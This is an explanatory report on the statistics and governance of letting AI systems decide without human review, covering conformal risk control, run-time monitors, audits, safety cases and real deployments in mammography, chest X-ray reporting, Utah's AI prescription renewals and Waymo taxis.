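Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 99%. A hospital could release a report when the set contains only "normal" and refer the case when the set contains both "normal" and "abnormal".

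However, the 99% applies to all cases together. A set that contains both answers can't be wrong, so all the errors fall on the other cases. If half of 10,000 cases have a single answer, as many as 100 of those 5,000 answers (2%) can be wrong.

Conformal risk control extends the method to a harm that the hospital chooses. Suppose the harm is a wrong decision that nobody reviews:

1. The hospital sets a limit *α* on the share of all cases that may end this way, such as 0.1%.
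2. It collects *n* calibration cases, which have known answers and played no part in training the model.
3. For each possible threshold, it counts the wrong decisions *k* that the model would make without referring the case.
4. It picks the lowest threshold for which (*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) is no more than *α*.

With 10,000 calibration cases and a limit of 0.1%, *k* can be at most nine. In the table above, a threshold of 0.95 leaves 15 wrong decisions, which is too many, but 0.99 leaves five. The hospital can use 0.99 or look for a slightly lower threshold that leaves no more than nine.

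The added 1 stands for the next patient. If that patient comes from the same population as the calibration cases, he is equally likely to be any one of the *n* + 1 people. The method assumes that his case will go wrong, so the limit holds on average even though nobody knows his diagnosis.

The method works for any model, however poor, because a poor model simply refers more cases. But the guarantee is an average in several ways:

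- It covers all cases, including referred ones, so the selective risk can be higher than *α*.
- It covers all patients together, so the errors can still be concentrated in one group.
- It averages over the calibration sets that the hospital might have collected, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too low.

Because of this last point, the method needs less data than the zero-failure bound. For a limit of one in 10,000, it needs at least 9,999 calibration cases with no errors, while the zero-failure bound needs about 30,000 for 95% confidence. A hospital that wants assurance about the particular threshold it chose still needs the larger number.

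The guarantee also depends on future cases resembling the calibration cases. Suppose 10,000 cases include 200 sick patients, and the only remaining errors are nine of those patients reported as normal. If an outbreak raises the number of sick patients to 1,000 in the next 10,000 cases and the model misses the same share of them, it will miss 45. The error rate is then 0.45%, more than four times the limit, even though the hospital followed every step correctly.

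Developers can correct for such changes if they learn the right answers quickly. The National Academies give the example of a car that predicts where other cars will go and can check its predictions a few seconds later. A hospital may learn about a missed tumour only after months or years, so its threshold can be out of date for a long time.

### When the model is confident and wrong

The reject option misses errors that the model makes with confidence. Developers can add checks to catch these errors without relying on the model's confidence, but each check will miss some kinds of errors too.

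A novelty detector compares a new input with what the model learned in training. The National Academies warn that networks learn only the features they need for their task. A network that distinguishes fire engines from police cars by colour may not detect that a fire engine is lying on its side. Developers can test the detector by leaving some kinds of object out of training, but they can't know before deployment whether unexpected inputs will resemble those objects.

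An operating-domain detector checks whether the system is in the conditions it was built for. A car that may drive itself only on motorways, by day and in good weather, can use satellite positioning to check that it is on a motorway and a camera to check for fog. If the detector relies on machine learning to recognise fog, it will sometimes be wrong too.

A second model can catch errors that the first one makes, as in the steel experiment. But if each model fails once in 1,000 cases, developers can't multiply the rates and expect both to fail only once in a million cases. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others. When one program fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too.

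### When there is no time to ask a person

A referral can also come too late. A car on a motorway covers 100 metres in about three seconds, and a driver who has been reading needs time to look up and understand the situation. When there isn't enough time for that, the system has to refer the decision to software instead.

That software doesn't have to solve the problem the model couldn't. In an example from the National Academies, a car can't identify an object 100 metres ahead. It can slow down and move closer until it recognises the object, turn up its headlights at night, or leave extra space if the object looks as if it could move. These responses may delay the car a little, but they make it safer, and it can start them before it knows what the object is.

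Engineers can also add a run-time monitor, a separate program that checks the system while it operates and switches to a simple fallback when necessary. Suppose a model controls the speed of a train. At speed *v* and braking rate *a*, the train needs a distance of *v*² ÷ (2*a*) to stop. At 40 metres per second and a braking rate of 1 metre per second squared, this is 800 metres. If the brakes take two seconds to respond, the train travels 80 metres before it starts to slow, so it needs 880 metres in total. At that speed, the monitor leaves the model in control as long as the track is clear for more than 880 metres, and otherwise applies the brakes.

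The monitor needs only a few lines of code, so engineers can check it far more thoroughly than they can check the model. They can also use it to make a stronger claim about the whole system. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains how to reason about a system in which one of two parts may be simple enough to be perfect. Suppose the model gives a dangerous command in one of 1,000 demanding situations, and engineers are 99% sure that the monitor has no faults. The system can fail only if the model fails and the monitor is faulty, so the chance of failure is at most

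0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid here because a hard situation can't change whether the monitor has a fault. With two complex programs, a hard situation makes both more likely to fail.

The calculation doesn't cover a fault outside the monitor, such as a sensor that fails to detect a car on the track. The monitor may also brake unnecessarily, which delays passengers and can cause injuries.

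A monitor needs a simple rule for what is dangerous. For trains, that rule can be based on braking distance, but nobody can write a short program that recognises a missed tumour. For X-rays, the fallback is usually a radiologist, who has more time to respond than a driver.

Vonderhaar and colleagues use the term "safe fail" for a system that remains in a safe state after failing. Which state is safe depends on the use. A radiation therapy machine can switch off its beam, and a train can usually stop. A car that stops in the fast lane may cause an accident, and an aircraft can't stop in flight, so its fallback must be able to fly it. Without such a fallback, a reject option doesn't make the flight much safer.

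### Auditing decisions after release

A hospital that releases normal reports unread can still have a radiologist reread a random sample later. Random selection matters because the model's most dangerous errors may be those it is most confident about, and a sample of uncertain cases would miss them.

Model B from the start of this report released 9,402 normal reports, of which two were wrong. Suppose the hospital releases that many every month and audits 300 of them. If the auditor finds no errors, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the released reports are wrong. If she overlooks 40% of errors, her 300 reports give as much information as 180 perfectly read ones, and the upper limit rises to 1.7%.

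An audit of this size can reveal a serious failure but can't confirm that a very low error rate still holds. To show that the rate is below one in 4,000, the hospital would need to audit 12,000 reports without finding an error. That would take 40 months, and the result would be valid only if the model and the patient population stayed about the same throughout. If an outbreak made one report in 860 wrong, a monthly sample would have only a 29% chance of including a wrong report. The hospital should therefore also watch for sudden changes in the number of flagged or referred patients, and compare old reports with later diagnoses.

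The hospital should decide before launch which results will bring back full review. If it waits until something goes wrong, it will be tempted to explain the errors away. At Model B's normal error rate, a sample of 300 contains at least one wrong report about 6% of the time, or once every 16 months. It contains two or more only about once in 500 months. If the error rate rose to 1%, 80% of samples would contain two or more. The hospital could therefore enlarge the sample after one error and have radiologists review every report after two.

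Human review should resume after certain changes, even if no error has occurred. The Furtwangen researchers recommend treating a system's output as unreliable when the system's settings change or the factory makes a new product, until someone has verified that the model is approved for the new conditions. A hospital could do the same when it buys a new X-ray machine.

Restoring review also requires people who can do it. If the hospital has cut radiologists because the model does most of their work, those who remain can't suddenly read another 9,402 images a month. The hospital would need to keep enough staff, have an agreement with another hospital, or accept that reports may be late.

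### Combining the evidence in a safety case

Developers can bring all this evidence together in a safety case. The National Academies point to UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, which requires evidence and reasoning for each safety claim.

Suppose a hospital wants to show that fewer than one in 1,000 of the normal reports it releases unread are wrong. Its safety case might contain the following:

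| Claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides only on adults' X-rays from approved machines | The domain detector referred all 3,000 test images of other kinds | An unusual kind of image that was not in the test |
| Released reports are accurate | No errors in 6,000 reports that the system would have released, checked against later diagnoses | Diseases that nobody has diagnosed yet |
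| Future patients resemble the test patients | Records of the data's origin, coverage and frequencies | An outbreak or a new group of patients |
| The hospital will notice if accuracy falls | Monthly audits and counts of flagged patients | Auditors who overlook the same tumours as the model |
| The hospital can restore review | A successful rehearsal with the available staff | Later staff cuts |

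The 6,000 error-free reports show an error rate below one in 2,000 only for patients like those in the test. The third claim is needed for this reason, and the evidence about the data supports it.

The errors allowed by each test must also be added together. Suppose the hospital takes 10,000 X-rays, of which 500 are unsuitable for the model, and releases 5,000 reports unread. The domain detector's test shows that it lets through fewer than one unsuitable image in 1,000, or 0.5 of the 500. The accuracy test allows at most 2.5 errors in 5,000 reports. Even if every unsuitable image that got through led to a wrong report, the total would be at most three errors in 5,000, or about one in 1,700. Each test gives 95% confidence, so the hospital can be at least 90% confident that both limits hold.

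The remaining doubt can matter more than the error rate itself. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, study how to make cautious claims when experts are not certain. Suppose that after considering all the evidence, experts are 99% sure that fewer than one released report in 1,000 is wrong. If they are mistaken, the safety case sets no limit on the error rate, and in the worst case every report is wrong. The chance that the next report is wrong could then be as high as

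0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.011, or about 1.1%.

This is 11 times the rate the hospital wanted to show, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. More testing before the launch would barely change it unless the testing also made the experts more certain that the test patients resemble the future ones. Audits can reduce it. If 10% of reports were wrong, a sample of 300 would almost certainly reveal the problem, so after the first audit the hospital can replace the 1 in the formula with 0.1, which lowers the result to about 0.2%.

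## Where do automated decisions already go unreviewed, and on what terms?

Driverless taxis already act on decisions that nobody approves. In medicine, the removal of expert review is still mostly at the stage of trials, permits and plans. A doctor may still check everything a system does, even when its makers call it autonomous.

### Mammograms that no radiologist would read

In many European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, although nearly all the women are healthy. The AITIC trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, tested a strategy in which an AI system clears some examinations without a radiologist reading them. The researchers applied both this strategy and standard reading to each of 31,301 women.

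The AI cleared 19,917 examinations, 63.6% of the total, and the radiologists' workload also fell by 63.6%. So the whole saving came from mammograms that radiologists would no longer read, and the other 11,384 took about as much reading as before.

Comparing the total number of cancers each strategy finds isn't enough to judge this one. If the AI helps radiologists find more cancers in the mammograms they still read, the total can rise even though the AI has cleared some women whose cancer two radiologists would have spotted. Every woman in the trial also had a standard reading, so the researchers could look for those women directly among the 19,917. If none of the 19,917 had cancer, the zero-failure bound would put the rate of missed cancers below about one in 6,600. Every ten cancers in the group would add about one miss per 2,000 cleared examinations.

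This comparison doesn't include cancers that both strategies miss. Those are found only when a woman develops symptoms or comes back for her next screening.

The standard reading also protected the women in the trial, since radiologists read even the mammograms the AI had cleared. AITIC therefore estimates what would happen without review. It doesn't show who would be liable for a missed cancer or whether a screening programme would notice if the AI got worse.

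In the MASAI trial in Sweden, which included more than 100,000 women, a radiologist read every examination, though the trial is sometimes cited as evidence for the same change. The AI decided whether a mammogram needed one reader or two and marked suspicious areas for the readers. This cut the number of readings by about 44%. Interval cancers, which are found between screenings, were no more common with AI than with standard reading. This is good evidence for replacing the second radiologist with AI, but the trial did not test removing both.

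### Chest X-rays reported as normal

British hospitals cannot currently let software report normal chest X-rays by itself, as the hospital in the earlier examples does, because the United Kingdom's regulations on medical radiation require a human operator to sign off each report. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (April 2026), Nash, Vaz and colleagues examined whether the country could allow it.

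The argument for changing the law is that radiology is short of staff. The UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and about 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. Nash and colleagues propose that the AI report the normal images and radiologists read the rest. The doctor who ordered an X-ray could still ask a radiologist to look at it.

The company Oxipit received the first European CE mark for software that autonomously reports chest X-rays showing no abnormality. A CE mark lets a manufacturer sell a device for a stated use, but it doesn't override national rules about who must sign a report.

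Making such software safer also makes it less useful. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which developers set the threshold so that the software caught more than 99% of abnormal X-rays, but it then recognised only 28% to 67% of the normal ones. If half of a hospital's 10,000 X-rays were normal, the software could release 1,400 to 3,350 of them unread, and radiologists would have to read the rest.

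*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies of software that separates normal from abnormal chest X-rays. On average, the software caught 97.8% of abnormal images. The table shows seven of the studies, with rates calculated from the counts in the review.

| Country | Patients | Share of X-rays cleared | Abnormal X-rays missed | Cleared X-rays that were abnormal |
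|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | General population | 54.8% | 0.1% | 1 in 1,090 |
| India | General population | 99.8% | 33.3% | 1 in 1,000 |
| United Arab Emirates | Visa applicants | 71.5% | 3.8% | 1 in 1,250 |
| South Korea | General population | 42.9% | 2.8% | 1 in 140 |
| Netherlands | Hospital patients | 53.0% | 8.0% | 1 in 49 |
| Singapore | Hospital patients | 28.6% | 2.4% | 1 in 20 |
| Denmark | Hospital patients | 8.5% | 0.9% | 1 in 13 |

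The last two columns can rank systems in opposite orders. In India, the software missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, yet only one in 1,000 of the images it cleared was abnormal, because almost everyone in the study was healthy. In Denmark, it missed fewer than 1% of the abnormal X-rays, but one in 13 of the images it cleared was abnormal, because 72% of the patients had abnormal X-rays. A hospital that compared the two results only by how reliable a "normal" report is would prefer the software from the Indian study, even though it missed a much larger share of the abnormal X-rays.

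In Denmark, the software cleared 130 of 1,529 images, or 8.5%, by the review's own counts. The review lists this share as 28%, but that is the share of normal images that the software recognised as normal.

The Russian result looks the best but needs the most care. It comes from a Moscow study by some of the researchers who wrote the review, and is the only large study in the review that ran under real working conditions. According to the review's counts, the software flagged 260,058 of 575,549 screening X-rays with no false alarms. This would mean that 45% of the people screened had an abnormal X-ray, whereas the usual figure given in the review's introduction is 1% to 20%. One possible explanation is that the calculation counted every flagged image as abnormal. If only 10% of the X-rays were abnormal, the software's 290 misses would be 0.5% of the abnormal ones instead of 0.1%.

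The review used radiologists' reports as its standard, so a clearance counts as correct if the radiologists also overlooked the abnormality. The definition of "abnormal" also varies between studies. Some count every old scar as abnormal, so many of the misses would not have harmed anyone.

Radiologists miss abnormalities too. In the Danish study, they noted abnormalities in their routine reports for 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays, while the AI flagged 99.1%. But a radiologist who leaves a harmless scar out of a report may have seen it and decided it wasn't worth mentioning.

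Vasilev and colleagues conclude that the technology is ready for clinical use, although they rate the certainty of their evidence as low. Five of the 11 studies had a high risk of bias, and nine used only retrospective data. In Moscow, autonomous sorting cut costs by 43.7% over five months. Vasilev and colleagues propose having two AI systems read each image and sending it to a radiologist if either flags it, which would still cut costs by 40.4%. Their expectation that this would eliminate the remaining clinically significant errors is too optimistic, because the two systems are likely to share some errors.

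Nash and colleagues are more cautious, and several of their objections would remain even if the software never misread an image:

- **There is no agreed definition of "normal".** An X-ray that is normal for an elderly patient with chronic lung disease may not be normal for a young adult. They want the profession or regulators to settle a definition before hospitals use the software, and manufacturers to publish the one they used in training.
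- **A normal X-ray doesn't always mean that nothing needs to be done.** A lifelong smoker who is coughing and losing weight may need a CT scan anyway. A radiologist who reads the request can recommend one, but software that sees only the image can't.
- **The remaining work gets harder.** Radiologists who see only difficult images may tire sooner and lose their sense of what a normal X-ray looks like. Trainees would have fewer normal images to learn from.
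- **Patients may not want it.** In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

Nobody has settled who would be liable if radiology software missed a tumour in an image that no professional saw. Under the instructions for current software, the professional who uses it is usually responsible for every decision, which makes little sense in that case. Some people would hold the manufacturer responsible, and others the hospital.

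Nash and colleagues suggest monitoring the software by having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays it has called normal. Hospitals currently find many errors when a second radiologist disagrees with the first, which can't happen if no radiologist has read the image before. Incident reports would not be enough, because staff rarely report problems with medical devices. The paper does not propose an error rate at which a hospital should go back to having radiologists read every image.

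### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, the US state of Utah announced that an AI system would renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) described Doctronic's system as the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills. State and federal law don't normally allow this. Utah waived its own requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

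A patient first proves who they are and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national record of dispensed drugs. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and whether the drug is working. If everything fits the guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it refers the patient to a doctor, so it has a reject option. It can only renew the roughly 190 drugs on an approved list, and it can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid.

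#### Three phases of review

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although it is titled a draft, both sides signed it in October 2025.

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the renewal goes straight to the pharmacy, and a doctor reviews every one afterwards.
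3. After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The first phase covers 250 patients in total, since the agreement refers to "the first 250 patients processed through the system" and doesn't mention drug classes in this context. Some accounts describe this phase differently. For example, *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program*, by the law firm Hooper Lundy, says doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class.

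The difference matters because 250 cases is a small sample. Even if the doctors found no errors and overlooked none, the zero-failure bound on the error rate would still be 3 ÷ 250, or 1.2%. The table also gives the limits for the later phases, assuming doctors review 100 renewals a month in phase three.

| Cases reviewed without an error | Error rate is below (95% confidence) | Chance of seeing an error if the true rate is 1 in 500 |
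|---|---|---|
| Phase one: 250 | 1.2% | 39% |
| Phases one and two together: 1,250 | 0.24% | 92% |
| One month of phase three: 100 | 3.0% | 18% |

These limits apply to the average renewal. The list has about 190 drugs, so 250 patients average little more than one per drug. If ten of them take a particular blood thinner and all ten renewals are correct, the error rate for that drug could still be as high as 26%. Counting 250 cases in each drug class would have given much better evidence about the riskier classes.

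The agreement also doesn't set a passing score for what the company must measure in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that the company must demonstrate consistent safety before the next phase begins. The 250 patients are therefore a minimum, and state officials decide what counts as consistent.

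#### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the remaining 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second doctor then reviewed those cases. For 97% of all recommended renewals, at least one doctor considered the renewal appropriate.

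For every 1,000 requests, this works out as follows:

| | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal | 720 |
| – first doctor agrees | 655 |
| – only the second doctor agrees | 43 |
| – neither doctor agrees | 22 |
| AI refers the patient to a doctor | 280 |
| – doctor agrees with the referral | 193 |
| – doctor finds the referral too cautious | 87 |

The second opinion could only improve the AI's score, because a second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first doctor objected. Nobody checked for renewals the first doctor had wrongly approved, so the 97% is not comparable to the 91%. A fair test would also have sent a sample of the approved renewals to a second doctor.

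Under the phase-three rules, all 720 renewals would have gone to the pharmacy, including the 22 that neither doctor approved. Monthly reviews of 5% to 10% of renewals would have included one or two of those 22. Not all 22 were mistakes, since a doctor who asks for a blood test may find the result is fine. Utah officials report that the disagreements carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk.

The reviewing doctors work for Doctronic and judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. They may have been prone to automation bias, and they could not notice a kidney problem the patient had not mentioned. The state has begun an independent evaluation. *Healthcare AI*, a set of State of Utah slides for the medical licensing board, also reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other. That is a reasonable standard for a system that replaces one doctor's judgement,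 but it does not measure whether patients stayed well.

About three months after the launch, Utah reported in its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had heard of no serious safety incidents and did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. A doctor was approving every renewal at that point, so the absence of incidents is weak evidence of what the AI would do alone.

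#### The dispute over suspending the pilot

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the pilot. They had learned of it only after it had started. They argued that a renewal is a medical decision, because a doctor has to consider each time whether the dose is still right and the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without this assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

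The state refused the next day, saying that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That review addresses the board's concern about phase one but not about the later phases, which are the purpose of the pilot. The officials also pointed out that they can change or cancel the pilot if it misses its safety benchmarks. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors.

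The criticism led to changes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, considers whether Doctronic should need access to a patient's full medical record. The record of dispensed drugs shows what a patient collected, but not a recent blood test, a new diagnosis or a hospital doctor's decision to stop the drug. The memorandum concedes that such information matters most for chronic diseases, which the pilot treats.

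The officials still advised against requiring access to patients' records. More than a fifth of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, and the requirement would shut many of them out. Pharmacists and telehealth doctors already renew prescriptions without full records. The officials recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and record the reasons when patients decline.

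They also argued that the approved list leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory tests. Yet the same memorandum proposes requiring recent laboratory results for four drugs on the list, three that prevent blood clots and a diuretic. It also proposes removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. State experts had vetted the list before the launch, so in this case reviewers found a hazard that an earlier review had let through. The state later reported in its slides that one drug had come off the list.

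#### Who is liable, and who can stop it

Utah agreed not to enforce its rules on professional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to the contract, as *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains. The waiver also covers a doctor whose name is on a renewal but who had no direct contact with the patient. Patients can still sue the company.

Doctronic's terms of service said that it could not be held liable for malpractice, and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In the May memorandum, the officials proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the damages limit for renewals. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet decided whether a company like this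 is responsible in the way a doctor would be, mostly because no one has brought them such a case.

A patient or pharmacist can send any renewal to a doctor, and the state can end the agreement at any time for any reason. But the agreement sets no number of errors that would automatically bring back full review.

The pilot was still in phase one seven months after the launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The best-known example of an AI that prescribes by itself therefore still had a human in the loop. The article describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases, far less than the agreement requires.

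One of Doctronic's founders also told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals, since doctors found many referrals too cautious. That could help patients, but it would weaken the evidence from phase one, because the doctors reviewed a more cautious system than the one that would work unreviewed. Mello warns of a similar problem she calls scope creep: once people have accepted a system, its vendor may be able to change it significantly with much less scrutiny.

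Utah extended the approach in October 2026 with three more pilots, for acne treatments, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026)). Nolla Health's acne system writes first prescriptions, not just renewals, and also has three stages of review by doctors (Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). This time the state announced outside evaluators along with the pilots (Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

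### Driverless cars

A car has to steer and brake many times a second, so developers of driverless taxis could not start with a person approving each decision, as in phase one in Utah. They started with a human on the loop, a safety driver who sat behind the wheel and could take over, and later removed that driver in selected areas.

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has the longest record of driving without anyone at the wheel. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in roughly four steps:

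1. It counts the crashes of its driverless cars, which it has to report to the federal government, and divides them by the miles driven.
2. It calculates the same rate for human drivers from police reports and mileage data for the same areas.
3. It adjusts the human rate for the kinds of road its cars use and for minor crashes that people never report.
4. It compares the two rates separately for each level of severity.

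Waymo reported that its cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries over 127 million miles, up to September 2025, than human drivers would have had over the same distance. This comparison measures harm directly, unlike agreement with a doctor.

Critics point out that Waymo's own researchers make the comparison and choose the adjustments. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic brakes, so a sober person in a new car would be harder to beat. The results also apply only to the cities and weather in which the cars have driven, and each software update changes the system that produced those results.

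The record is also still short for judging deaths. The United States has roughly one road death for every 80 million miles driven. By the zero-failure bound, a company would need about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars have a lower death rate. Serious injuries are more common, so comparing them takes far fewer miles.

Crash rates can miss dangerous behaviour that has not hurt anyone yet. For example, they did not count the times Waymo's cars illegally drove past stopped school buses, when children may be crossing. Waymo recalled its software over this in December 2025.

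Waymo also has remote staff. When a car's software can't interpret something, such as an unusual road closure, it can request help from them. They look through the car's cameras and answer a question or suggest a path. They don't watch every car or drive the cars remotely, and the software keeps control of the driving. This works as a reject option only when the car can safely wait, so it doesn't help when a child runs into the road.

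Remote help for driverless cars can also be too slow when many cars need it at once. When a power cut switched off traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars sent so many requests for confirmation that responses were delayed, and some cars blocked the streets.

When a car has no driver, responsibility moves towards the company. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires an authorised company to answer for how the car drives. In the United States, the rules differ between states.

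If the cars turn out to be unsafe, a regulator can order a return to safety drivers or take the cars off the road, but it can't restore approval of each manoeuvre. In 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Waymo's competitor Cruise after one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian along the street.

### How the terms compare

Aviation has no comparable case yet, because EASA's guidance for level 3 is still a draft. The table sets out the terms for the other four.

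| | Mammograms (AITIC) | Chest X-rays | Renewals in Utah | Driverless taxis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions without prior review | None yet; in the trial's strategy, 64% of examinations | "Normal" reports, where the law allows it | None in phase one; all the AI's renewals from phase two | All driving |
| Main evidence | Standard reading of the same women | Comparison with radiologists' reports | Agreement with the company's doctors | Crashes per mile |
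| Who handles the rest | Radiologists | Radiologists | Doctors | Remote staff, if the car can wait |
| Who is liable | Not tested | Unsettled | Patients can sue the company; courts have not ruled | Mostly the company |
| What restores review | Not tested | Audits proposed, without a set limit | The state's decision | Recall or loss of permit |

Evidence about training data played a small part in all four. Utah's agreement states that Doctronic trained its AI on established medical protocols, but it doesn't require the company to show what the data contain. Instead, the state limits which drugs and patients are eligible, and it removes a drug if experts object. Nash and colleagues consider the quality and diversity of training data crucial, but not a substitute for testing the software on every group of patients it will serve.

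Explanations did not determine which cases went unreviewed in any of them. The closest equivalent in Utah is a log of every decision point, which a doctor or official can later use to reconstruct how the AI reached a renewal. The doctors in phase one also assess the quality of the AI's reasoning. The log and the assessments can both help people find faults in the system, as explanations did for developers, but a pharmacist doesn't have to read either before filling a renewal.

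Comparisons of results provided the most important evidence, and their quality depended on how soon the outcomes were known. A crash is obvious within seconds, but a missed cancer may take years to appear, and the harm from renewing a prescription when the patient needed a blood test may never be traced back to the renewal. Utah and the X-ray researchers therefore measured agreement with doctors, which can be checked immediately but can't reveal mistakes that doctors and the AI share.
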